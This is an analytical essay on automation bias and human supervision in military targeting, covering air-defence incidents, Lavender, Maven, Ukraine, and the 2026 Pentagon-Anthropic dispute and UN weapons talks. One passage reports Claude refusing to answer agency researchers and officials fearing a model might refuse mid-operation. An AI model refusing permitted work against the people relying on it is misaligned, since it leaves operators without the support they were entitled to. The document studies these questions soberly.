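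The error rate in this record depends on the denominator. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft destroyed in eleven engagements, or 18%. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, counts three incidents in twelve, but in the third the Patriot did not fire. Its radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the radar. A Defense Science Board task force, which reviewed Patriot for the Pentagon, compared nine engagements of real ballistic missiles with 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The two losses are a small share of those flights but a large share of engagements because real missiles were so rare compared with friendly aircraft, which is the base-rate problem again.

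The Army could have known about much of this beforehand. According to Ding, testers had found that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had also performed poorly in many exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. After 1991, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience.

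Hawley has a stake in this account because he wrote an unpublished paper in 1992 warning about this kind of automation, and the shootdowns proved him right. He is also the only source for an Army investigator's remark that the paper "predicted everything that happened". But the task force independently described operators whom the Army had trained to trust the software, which supports his main point.

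After a Patriot unit shot down an F-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively ended Patriot's role in the war, because a ballistic missile can hit before permission arrives. Patriot units didn't fire again, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the stricter rule was never tested against one.

### Correct data on the Vincennes

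On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft and guides weapons, correctly showed the airliner climbing. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and told the captain that it was descending. He decided to fire about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

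There is little evidence that anyone saw the correct altitude and chose not to believe it, but Bode and Watts note that people sometimes call this a case of "under-trust", in which operators wrongly ignore a machine's output. That would make it a deadly error related to algorithm aversion. Ding discusses two other explanations.

One explanation concerns the number that Aegis gave to each aircraft it tracked. The system may have automatically changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, to match the one used by a nearby frigate, the Sides. It then assigned 4474 to an American plane that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about 4474 would have received accurate data showing the American plane's descent, not the airliner's flight. Ding treats this account as possible but not settled.

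The alternative explanation is that operators mistook the airliner's decreasing distance for decreasing altitude. The display didn't show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so they had to work it out in their heads or on paper from readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, who had helped design Aegis at the contractor RCA, told Ding that he had argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing this rate. His managers objected that there was little room on the display and that the radar might not support the calculation. Jaffe was recalling a decades-old dispute in which he had taken a side, but a 1989 engineering article also describes the missing indicator.

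On either explanation, the computer held accurate data that didn't reach the person who decided. An inspector who checked only whether the system had recorded the right altitude would have passed Aegis, even though the captain lacked the information that meaningful human control requires.

The Sides is the closest thing to a control group. It received the same radar data over a link, and its captain held fire because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". But the Sides had no Aegis, and the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, so the comparison can't show whether the display, the fighting or the captain explains why only the Vincennes fired.

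Rules of engagement also mattered. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the captain decided not to engage it. The Navy then gave its captains more freedom to fire, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Congress that they should act aggressively if they genuinely believed they were under threat. The Navy had in effect told captains that waiting was the worse mistake, which lowered the evidence they needed before firing.

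The official investigation mainly blamed human error under stress. Ding notes that its report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. He argues that boards of inquiry, whose members are mostly operators, avoid implicating the senior officials who buy weapons. Although this argument supports Ding's own thesis that such accidents begin in software procurement, the report does leave RCA out.

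### Mistakes without a machine's advice

On 14 April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. No software had recommended the attack. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters didn't know this. One investigation found 130 human errors that contributed to the shootdown.

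In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader describes a similar mistake in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm that the enemy was approaching. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers. His sources agreed but were all wrong, which can happen with or without a computer among them.

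These cases show that people also misidentify targets without automation, so a wrongful attack involving an automated system wasn't necessarily caused by the automation. They don't show that automation is harmless, and nobody has reliable figures for how often wrongful attacks happen with or without it.

### From control to supervision

Bode and Watts catalogued what 28 air-defence systems from around the world do automatically. They conclude that decades of upgrades have moved operators from active control to passive supervision, in roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator has little to do for hours, then has to understand a complicated system well enough to overrule it almost at once. In automatic mode, several short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

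The catalogue is better evidence of what the weapons can do than of how operators use them. Some of its information comes from manufacturers, who advertise speed and automation, and a weapon that can fire in six seconds may spend most of its service life in manual mode. Bode and Watts then examine incidents in detail, but they chose ones that ended in disaster, so these cases can't show how often supervision works.

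The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shows how many things can fail together. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing US troops, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down the airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. A Revolutionary Guards commander said the crew had been told several times that cruise missiles were on their way. He said the operator tried to get authorisation but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. If that is true, the operator fired without the consent he was supposed to have. But the commander had a reason to blame one man, and it is uncertain whether the system was in manual or automatic mode.

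### Certify the weapon or strengthen the supervisor

Mary Cummings ran simulations that tested supervisors of drones and Tomahawks. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that asking people to make lethal decisions under time pressure, with too much information and much of it wrong, is "very far from meaningful human control". She would replace the demand for control with a demand for certification at two levels, a conclusion many campaigners would reject. A senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Separately, rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon identifies targets and follows the rules of engagement better than people do in similar circumstances.

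Her position depends on how uncertain the target is. She thinks missiles can already hit a mapped building more reliably than a pilot can. In 2019, she considered computer vision too unreliable to identify moving or unexpected targets, and thought people had to keep doing it. She believes that if machines one day identified such targets better than people, armies would be obliged to use them.

Bode and Watts start from much the same evidence of human failure and want stronger control. They propose that international law require operators to understand both the situation and how the system selects targets, and to be able to question the machine's decisions. They would also keep the option to abort an attack. The task force on Patriot likewise recommended "more operator involvement and control".

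The Patriot record poses problems for both sides. Testers found the fault that later contributed to the Tornado's loss before the Army fielded the system, but the Army fielded it anyway. Certification would have helped only if someone had been willing to withhold it. Tests also have to resemble combat, and Ding cites government auditors who found that crews in Aegis trials could guess roughly when and from where a simulated threat would come. But stronger control isn't much help to an operator who has a minute to decide and no second source of information, and requiring outside permission may leave a base undefended.

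Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack but wants expert crews who know when to doubt the system. He thinks a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice. This suggests certifying crew and software together, since a system that passes its tests with engineers operating it may fail with a newly trained lieutenant. When there is time to check a target, good test results for the weapon alone are a weak reason to give up the check.

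### How long officers looked at Lavender's targets

There is much less evidence from recent wars. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine about Lavender, software for identifying suspected Hamas members. The report alleged that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the system, despite evidence that it was wrong up to 10% of the time.

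Yuval Abraham's original 2024 article relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) repeats that operators spent "mere seconds" on a target but gives no source, so it doesn't confirm the claim.

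Both sides agree that the software existed and that people used it in some way. It isn't known how typical the 20 seconds was, how many targets officers rejected, or what other analysts checked before or afterwards.

If the allegation is true, the check was almost useless. Confirming that a target was male would catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a man who merely shared a phone with a fighter. The officers' approvals might also have little to do with automation bias as psychologists study it. They said the army didn't require them to examine why the system had chosen someone, so an officer who privately doubted the software could have approved the same targets. That would explain how Israeli personnel could discount software in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, where they were free to refuse, and still have followed it in Gaza.

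### Maven and the school in Minab

American officials have confirmed that AI helped with airstrikes in the 2026 war with Iran. Keating, citing Bloomberg, writes that US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control software. Hehir reports that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in four days. Governments have reasons to advertise such numbers. The numbers also don't show how long anyone reviewed each target, because planners can prepare target files years before a war.

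The claim most often made for Maven is that it saves staff. Emelia Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University reported an estimate that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use the system to match, with about 20 people, the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison is about output in exercises, so it doesn't establish that 20 people would catch as many bad targets as 2,000, and it may not describe the staff who worked on Iran.

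On that first day, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Keating reports that it killed more than 150 people, mostly children, while Hehir puts the toll at nearly 200 children and teachers. Keating attributes the strike to data in the system that were probably outdated, and Hehir says that most of the blame has gone to human error. Neither account establishes whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether anyone could see how old the data were, or how long a person looked at them. According to Keating, Palantir later upgraded the software to re-examine the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation. The upgrade shows that the company saw a weakness to fix, but it doesn't establish that this weakness caused the strike.

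Bad data can get past human reviewers without any AI. In May 1999, during NATO's campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a supply warehouse about 500 yards away. Technology and Society attributes the mistake partly to faulty maps and to a review process that missed the error, although planners typically have days or weeks to prepare such a strike. To blame AI for Minab, an investigator would have to show that slower planning with the same data would probably have spared the school. That is possible, since an analyst with a week might have looked at a recent photograph, but there is no public evidence either way.

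There may never be a record of whether AI was used in some strikes. Hehir reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in its 2024 strikes in Iraq, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used. A military that doesn't record this can't meet the accountability condition, however carefully its officers review targets.

### False intelligence about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran because an analyst who used AI had misidentified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Keating). CNN's sources called the analyst's report "entirely false". Someone caught the error before the boarding, but military planes were already in the air, and one source thought the mistake had "almost started a war".

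The sources are anonymous, and that last claim is an opinion about something that didn't happen. Keating says the incident looks like a textbook case of automation bias, but that outsiders don't know how the analyst used the AI. The software may have invented the cargo, or it may have accurately summarised a bad document. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad analysts failed to question their sources long before AI, though she thinks AI makes such overconfidence easier.

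The error apparently reached the people planning the boarding as ordinary intelligence, which they had no particular reason to treat as a machine's output. No operator was shown a target label. Learning how somebody discovered the mistake would be at least as useful as learning how it entered, because that check worked when others had failed.

### Operators in Ukraine

Little of the published evidence from Ukraine measures human supervision, although the war offers far more experience of drone warfare than any laboratory. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes two systems in which people have very different roles. Avengers analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets before any attack. Octopus, an interceptor drone, destroys incoming Russian drones without anyone approving each interception.

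The article suggests that exhausted reviewers may rubber-stamp Avengers' output. This is plausible, but the number of targets alone doesn't prove it. If targets arrived evenly and each check took 90 seconds, two analysts on duty at all times could check 12,000 a week. If each check took 15 minutes, about 18 would have to be on duty. The article doesn't give the number of reviewers, the time they spend on each target or the share they reject, any of which would be more informative than the total.

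The record is clearer about the conditions in which Ukrainian operators work. One brigade reportedly lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and frontline units often have only 50% to 60% of their authorised strength. An operator in such a unit may have nobody to consult and a strong reason to finish quickly. Ukrainian officials need weapons and foreign support, so they have an interest in presenting autonomy as necessary and human validation as intact.

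Requiring human consent for Octopus interceptions could let some drones reach a city during a mass attack. A wrong interception may also do less harm than a wrong strike on a vehicle if no crewed aircraft are nearby, but the Patriot shootdowns show that crewed aircraft are sometimes present.

### Causes that the experiments leave out

The Patriot cases fit some of the laboratory results well. Like the students at Merced, the crew that shot down the Tornado had little except the system's classification to go on. Long quiet periods also wore down attention, as the vigilance studies would predict. The Army's air-defence commander described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In the F-18 case, an officer misunderstood what would happen if nobody intervened. This is a danger of management by exception, but the volunteers in Rebensky and colleagues'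 simulation never faced it because they could correct a label at any time.

But in the air-defence cases, much of what went wrong had happened before the operator looked at the screen.

| Incident | What the crew was prepared for | Time to decide | What the crew lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | An Iranian air attack during a gunboat fight | About 4 minutes | A clear display of the airliner's climb |
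| Tornado, 2003 | Missile attacks | About 1 minute | A reply from the aircraft's transponder |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Cruise missiles | About 10 seconds | Contact with commanders and a wider picture of air traffic |

The experiments in which people decided whether to attack hardly varied these conditions. Participants received one set of instructions and no alarming news partway through. The information they judged was current, though it was sometimes blurred or shown only briefly. A reviewer with an outdated database entry, by contrast, could study it for an hour and still approve a strike on a school. Participants also had no quota or deadline for the day's strikes, whereas a commander's demand for 1,000 targets by evening roughly determines how much checking each one gets.

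Researchers could test some of these causes with existing methods. They could tell half of the crews that cruise missiles are on the way, then an hour later send an airliner across everyone's screen. They could also give all crews an out-of-date photograph of a building but print the date on only half of the copies. If crews who see the date reject the target far more often, adding dates to target files would be an easy improvement. If they don't, someone would have to check the age of the data before a target reaches the operator.

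## Reconnaissance support and authority to engage in policy debates

Most rules on autonomous weapons apply only to machines that can attack, so they don't cover the software and analysts that prepare a target before an operator sees it. Governments and companies justify this by arguing that software that finds or labels objects informs a decision but doesn't take part in it, because a person still has to decide what to do about those objects. They count software as taking part in the decision if it selects a target, approves an attack or releases a weapon.

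A simple test is to ask what happens if everyone ignores the software. A weapon under management by exception will attack, whereas a label will have no effect. The test works well for approval and release but less well for selection. Software that shows an analyst 40 of the 400 vehicles on a road hasn't attacked anything, but nobody will examine the other 360.

### One video feed, from surveillance to strike

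Suppose a drone films a supply road for a week. Recognition software draws a box around each vehicle and labels it, and nobody changes the software or its settings all week.

| Day | What people do with the boxes | What they call the work |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Count vehicles to learn what normal traffic looks like | Surveillance |
| Tuesday | Look for a type of truck that has carried rockets | Reconnaissance |
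| Wednesday | Follow one such truck to a walled yard and save its track | Target development |
| Thursday | Copy the label and coordinates into a strike request | Target nomination |
| Friday | Check that the boxed truck is still the right one while a commander decides | Support to an engagement |

The most important change comes on Thursday, because from then on somebody may attack based on the software's label. The army may not notice this change, since it has installed nothing new, but it should affect how accurate the software has to be. If the software labels 5% of farm trucks as military, an analyst counting traffic can correct the total, but one who has to decide about a single truck can't make that correction.

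The software's legal category changes later, if at all. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed platforms. If this drone only films and another aircraft drops a guided bomb, the rules for semi-autonomous weapons cover the bomb but not the labels that led to the strike. If the army mounts a missile on the drone and uses the software to cue it, the software becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive allows such a weapon to cue and prioritise targets as long as an operator selects them, so the software could still do the same work without the senior review that autonomous weapons need.

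### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. In the founding memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work told the project team to automate part of the analysis for the campaign against Islamic State. He expected this to "increase actionable intelligence, and enhance military decision-making". The team wanted software that could recognise 38 classes of object, and Google supplied some of the machine-learning technology.

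When Google's role became public in March 2018, the company said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had told them the technology wouldn't fly drones or launch weapons. They replied that this ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it to help with those tasks.

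Anyone with access to the software could check Google's claim that it flagged images for people to review. Google also said the uses were non-offensive, but that depended on what the Pentagon did with the flagged images, which Google didn't control. Work's memo gives little support for the claim of non-offensive use, since the campaign against Islamic State included air strikes and "actionable" intelligence is intelligence that somebody can act on.

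However, the employees' argument is broad enough to cover maps, weather forecasts and databases, which can also help an army attack. The employees avoided this problem by asking Google to stay out of "the business of war" altogether. That position is consistent, but it gives no guidance to a company that wants to do some military work.

Google announced in June 2018 that it wouldn't renew the contract. Its new AI principles ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury" to people, but allowed other work for armed forces. The word "directly" left open much the same question as "non-offensive" had. Google dropped these exclusions in February 2025. Maven continued with other suppliers, and in early 2024 a US military official told Bloomberg that the project's recognition software had helped find targets for air strikes. The employees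 were right about where the project was heading, although this doesn't show that any of Google's work was still in use by then.

### Germany's leased drones

Germany had a version of this argument in which AI played little part. From 2010 it leased Israeli Heron 1 drones for Afghanistan and used them only for reconnaissance. In 2018 it agreed to lease the larger Heron TP, which can carry missiles, for about €900 million. The coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats (SPD) left parliament to decide separately whether to arm the drones, after a legal, constitutional and ethical assessment.

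The defence ministry argued that arming drones with missiles would protect German troops. A patrol under fire could see its attackers on an unarmed drone's video but still have to wait for an allied aircraft. After watching for hours, the drone's crew might also know the scene better than a pilot who had just arrived. In December 2020 Norbert Walter-Borjans, the SPD's co-leader, objected that only a very thin line separated defending soldiers from killing by joystick, and his party withheld its support. The next coalition, led by the SPD, agreed in 2021 to permit armed drones under binding conditions and rejected lethal autonomous weapons beyond human control. Parliament's budget committee approved the missiles in April 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

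Germany had taken part in engagements even though its drones were unarmed. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein ordered American jets to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz. He relied on video from the aircraft and on an informant who said that only insurgents were present. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. In 2017, Germany apparently provided reconnaissance for an attack that others decided on. German media reported that a German Tornado had photographed a school building near Raqqa shortly before coalition aircraft bombed it, reportedly killing dozens of people who had taken shelter there.

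The two cases differ legally. German prosecutors could investigate Klein because he was known to have given the order, though they dropped the case in 2010. It is much harder to say what the Tornado crew, or whoever passed on their pictures, should answer for, because they may not have known why the coalition wanted the pictures.

The German debate is nevertheless the best example of how the line can be useful. A missile is easy to see and parliament has to approve the money for it, so members got a separate vote on whether to add it. The ministry probably wouldn't have needed such a vote to change what analysts did with the video, or to add software that ranked targets for an ally.

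### What Anthropic refused, and what it allowed

In 2018 the employees had objected to reconnaissance support. The 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, involved weapon engagement itself. According to an April order from the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024. The order says the department broke with the company because Anthropic wouldn't contractually authorise Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass domestic surveillance.

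Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a more detailed timeline, based on the court's later opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

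The disagreement was narrower than it may sound. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Palantir had also built Claude into Maven, by then a command-and-control system that helps officers choose targets. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on the school in Minab, but that such a use wouldn't have crossed Anthropic's red lines. The company wanted humans to make the decision to attack, but accepted the risk that Claude would help them make it badly.

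In a CNBC interview on 20 November, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. This contradicts RedState's account, but he may have had different terms in mind. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers, but its ordinary policy is stricter. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the new version of that policy, which took effect eight days before the interview, explicitly covers guidance and control software and the arming of drones. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

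Battle management is also where the distinction between informing and taking part is hardest to apply. The software might list the available aircraft, match each one to a target and draft orders for a commander to sign. The commander makes every decision, but if she signs forty drafts in an hour, the software has done most of the selecting.

### The state of the case in late November 2026

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the designation under a military procurement statute was illegal. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government and could not articulate a basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

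On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product's functions. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so it was enough that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions.

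The government's evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would break its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, adds that officials feared loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. That fear is reasonable for software that troops depend on, but it is a weaker argument against a contractual ban that both sides know about beforehand, because the army can use something else for the forbidden task. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the statute doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

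On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, particularly since full appeals courts rehear few cases.

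The military has largely stopped using Claude. It kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September, after the 180-day limit had passed, officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work to other models. The department has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products, including inside Maven. Michael made a narrower claim on CNBC, that the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities" or supply-chain work.

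The courts are deciding whether the government may exclude a supplier over restrictions the supplier sets, and what procedure it must follow. Even a final ruling for Anthropic wouldn't settle whether software may take part in an attack. The Pentagon could still insist on "any lawful use" in its next contract, and US policy doesn't prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

### Contract terms that sound alike

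OpenAI took much of the work that Anthropic lost, and it also claims to limit military use of its technology. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the principles that OpenAI published in July. Under these principles, its defence contracts do not allow its technology to be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for "high-stakes automated decisions".

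These terms don't obviously cover software that only recommends targets to a person. According to earlier reports on the contract, the restriction on autonomous weapons applied where the rules already require human control. If so, it adds little to the law, because the directive permits autonomous weapons after a review. This may be why the Pentagon could accept one company's restriction and refuse an almost identical-sounding one from another company.

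Outsiders usually can't compare the terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes military contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. The suppliers can't see every use of their models either. If Amodei didn't know whether officers had used Claude in planning one of the war's most notorious strikes, Anthropic would have had trouble telling whether they were keeping to its limits. A company can train its model to refuse some requests, but a request to rank a list of coordinates by priority may look the same whether a person or a missile will receive the answer.

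### What the UN talks cover

A similar distinction appears in international negotiations. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In March 2026, the chair of the expert group circulated a revised text that described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks.

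A system has to do all of this to fit the description. An interceptor drone that finds and destroys its own targets would qualify, but a program that lists people for an officer to approve would not, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on each name. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) draws the same contrast with remotely operated drones, whose operators may make every decision about targets and force. It also notes that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack, which would make it hard to know when the rules apply.

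The March description excludes systems in which a person must approve each attack from the talks. Automation bias is worst in those systems, because people can over-rely on a machine only if they have some part in the decision. Outside the talks, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it say they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration isn't binding and gives no way to measure whether the training has worked.

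Even on autonomous weapons, the talks have moved slowly. In March, the American delegation opposed the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgment and care", which other delegations found too weak. The expert group eventually reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. Ahead of the treaty's review conference in November, Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

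The conference ended early on 21 November by giving the expert group a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remains possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

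The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so even a large majority can't force a decision. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to prepare for talks outside the convention. States banned anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not join those bans.

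Decision-support software would remain mostly unregulated whichever path is taken, unless someone broadens the discussion to include it. Campaigners have reasons not to ask for that now. They have spent more than ten years getting states to agree on what an autonomous weapon is, and proposing to add every program that helps choose a target would give opponents another reason to delay.

### Why the line is worth keeping

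The strongest practical reason to separate support from engagement is that it makes one person answerable. If a commander must approve every strike, an investigator knows whom to question first, as prosecutors did after Kunduz. If the rules instead divided responsibility for the decision among everyone whose work influenced it, dozens of analysts and programmers would each hold a small share, and the commander could blame all of them.

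The line also falls where mistakes become permanent. Before impact, an analyst can correct a wrong label in a database or a lawyer can question it, but nobody can undo the mistake afterward. It makes sense to have the strictest rules for the last step that anyone can reverse.

Inspectors can also check the line without judging anyone's state of mind, by testing whether a weapon fires when the operator does nothing and checking the log to see who pressed the button. They have no comparable test for "undue influence". A rule covering everything that informs an attack would include even weather forecasts, and armies would probably ignore it or comply only on paper.

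The line assigns responsibility correctly and brings all of these benefits only when the approval is a real decision. The log shows a name and a time even when it isn't, so an inspector who checks only the log will report that the system complies.

### How recommendations shape what a person approves

Suppose 400 vehicles use the road in a day and a commander has time to consider ten. Software ranks all 400, and she examines the top ten carefully and approves six strikes. An engineer then changes how the software weighs a vehicle's speed against its route, and the next day a different ten rank highest. She examines them just as carefully, by the same standards, and again approves six strikes. The engineer's adjustment may have determined who died, even though the commander made every decision herself.

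This isn't necessarily bad, because someone or something has to choose which ten to look at, and a tired analyst going through the video in order would also miss most of the road. But the ranking is part of selecting the targets, and nobody reviews it that way. A commander who checks each proposal perfectly will reject unlawful targets but won't know whether the list left out better ones.

Approval can also be nominal. The experiments had different results on how readily people give in to a machine, but even a careful officer can't check much if the unit expects an answer in 20 seconds.

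The line is also easy to move. If officers approve 99% of a system's proposals for a year, somebody will suggest replacing approval with a veto to save time. The software needn't change. The record of agreement will look like evidence that the switch is safe, although nobody can tell from an approval rate alone whether anyone was checking the proposals.

### Many lawful strikes

Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers behind the Israeli strike-approval experiments, and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that producing targets faster erodes restraint even when each strike is lawful, a problem that better approval wouldn't solve.

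The law of armed conflict mostly judges attacks one at a time. An attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and software that finds 50 a day. If the army hits every target and kills an average of one civilian per strike, it kills 18,250 civilians a year with the software instead of 100, yet every strike might pass the legal test as easily as before.

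In the first case, the analysts' limited time kept the number down. Nobody had chosen that limit to protect civilians, and when software removes it, no rule replaces it. Commanders also had to decide which targets were worth an attack, because they couldn't hit everyone the law allowed them to hit.

The calculation assumes that the extra targets are as valuable as the original ones. But an army would presumably find its enemy's senior commanders first, and later targets would be more junior. A strike on a junior fighter brings less military advantage, so the law permits less harm to civilians. If officers applied this rule properly, the average harm per strike should fall as the target list grew. Bombs and aircraft are also limited, and a commander with a longer list could choose the targets with the fewest civilians nearby.

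A military could check whether it uses the choice in that way by comparing its own records of target seniority and expected civilian harm per strike from before and after it introduced the software. If the targets became less senior but the expected harm it accepted didn't fall, the argument would have strong support. Without such figures, the danger is plausible, but its frequency is unknown.

British plans show why the question will keep coming up. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, costing more than £1 billion, to connect what it calls sensors, deciders and effectors. In the defence ministry's example, a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a threat, and an F-35, a drone or a cyber operation then disables it. Since 2022, Britain's policy has opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate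 human involvement". The web is compatible with that policy because a decider comes between the sensor and the weapon. But faster sensors and better connections will send each decider more proposals, and spending on speed doesn't by itself give deciders more time to refuse them.

### Rules for decision support

In December 2024, the UN General Assembly asked states for their views on military AI other than autonomous weapons, so the subject at least has a separate forum. CSIS's proposal to treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system would go further by bringing targeting software, including Maven and the software that ranks vehicles, under the Pentagon's own reviews. Its weakness is breadth, because almost any military database can supply information for an attack, and the reviews may cover too many systems to examine any of them properly.

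A narrower rule could start to apply on the Thursday of the video example. Once somebody copies a machine's label or ranking into a strike request, the software would count as targeting software, whatever purpose its maker sold it for. The army would then have to test it on decisions about single objects, and record which version produced the label and how old the underlying data were. Analysts who only count traffic wouldn't have to do anything. After a strike, an investigator could at least establish whether AI had contributed, which the Pentagon couldn't do for its 2024 strikes in Iraq.

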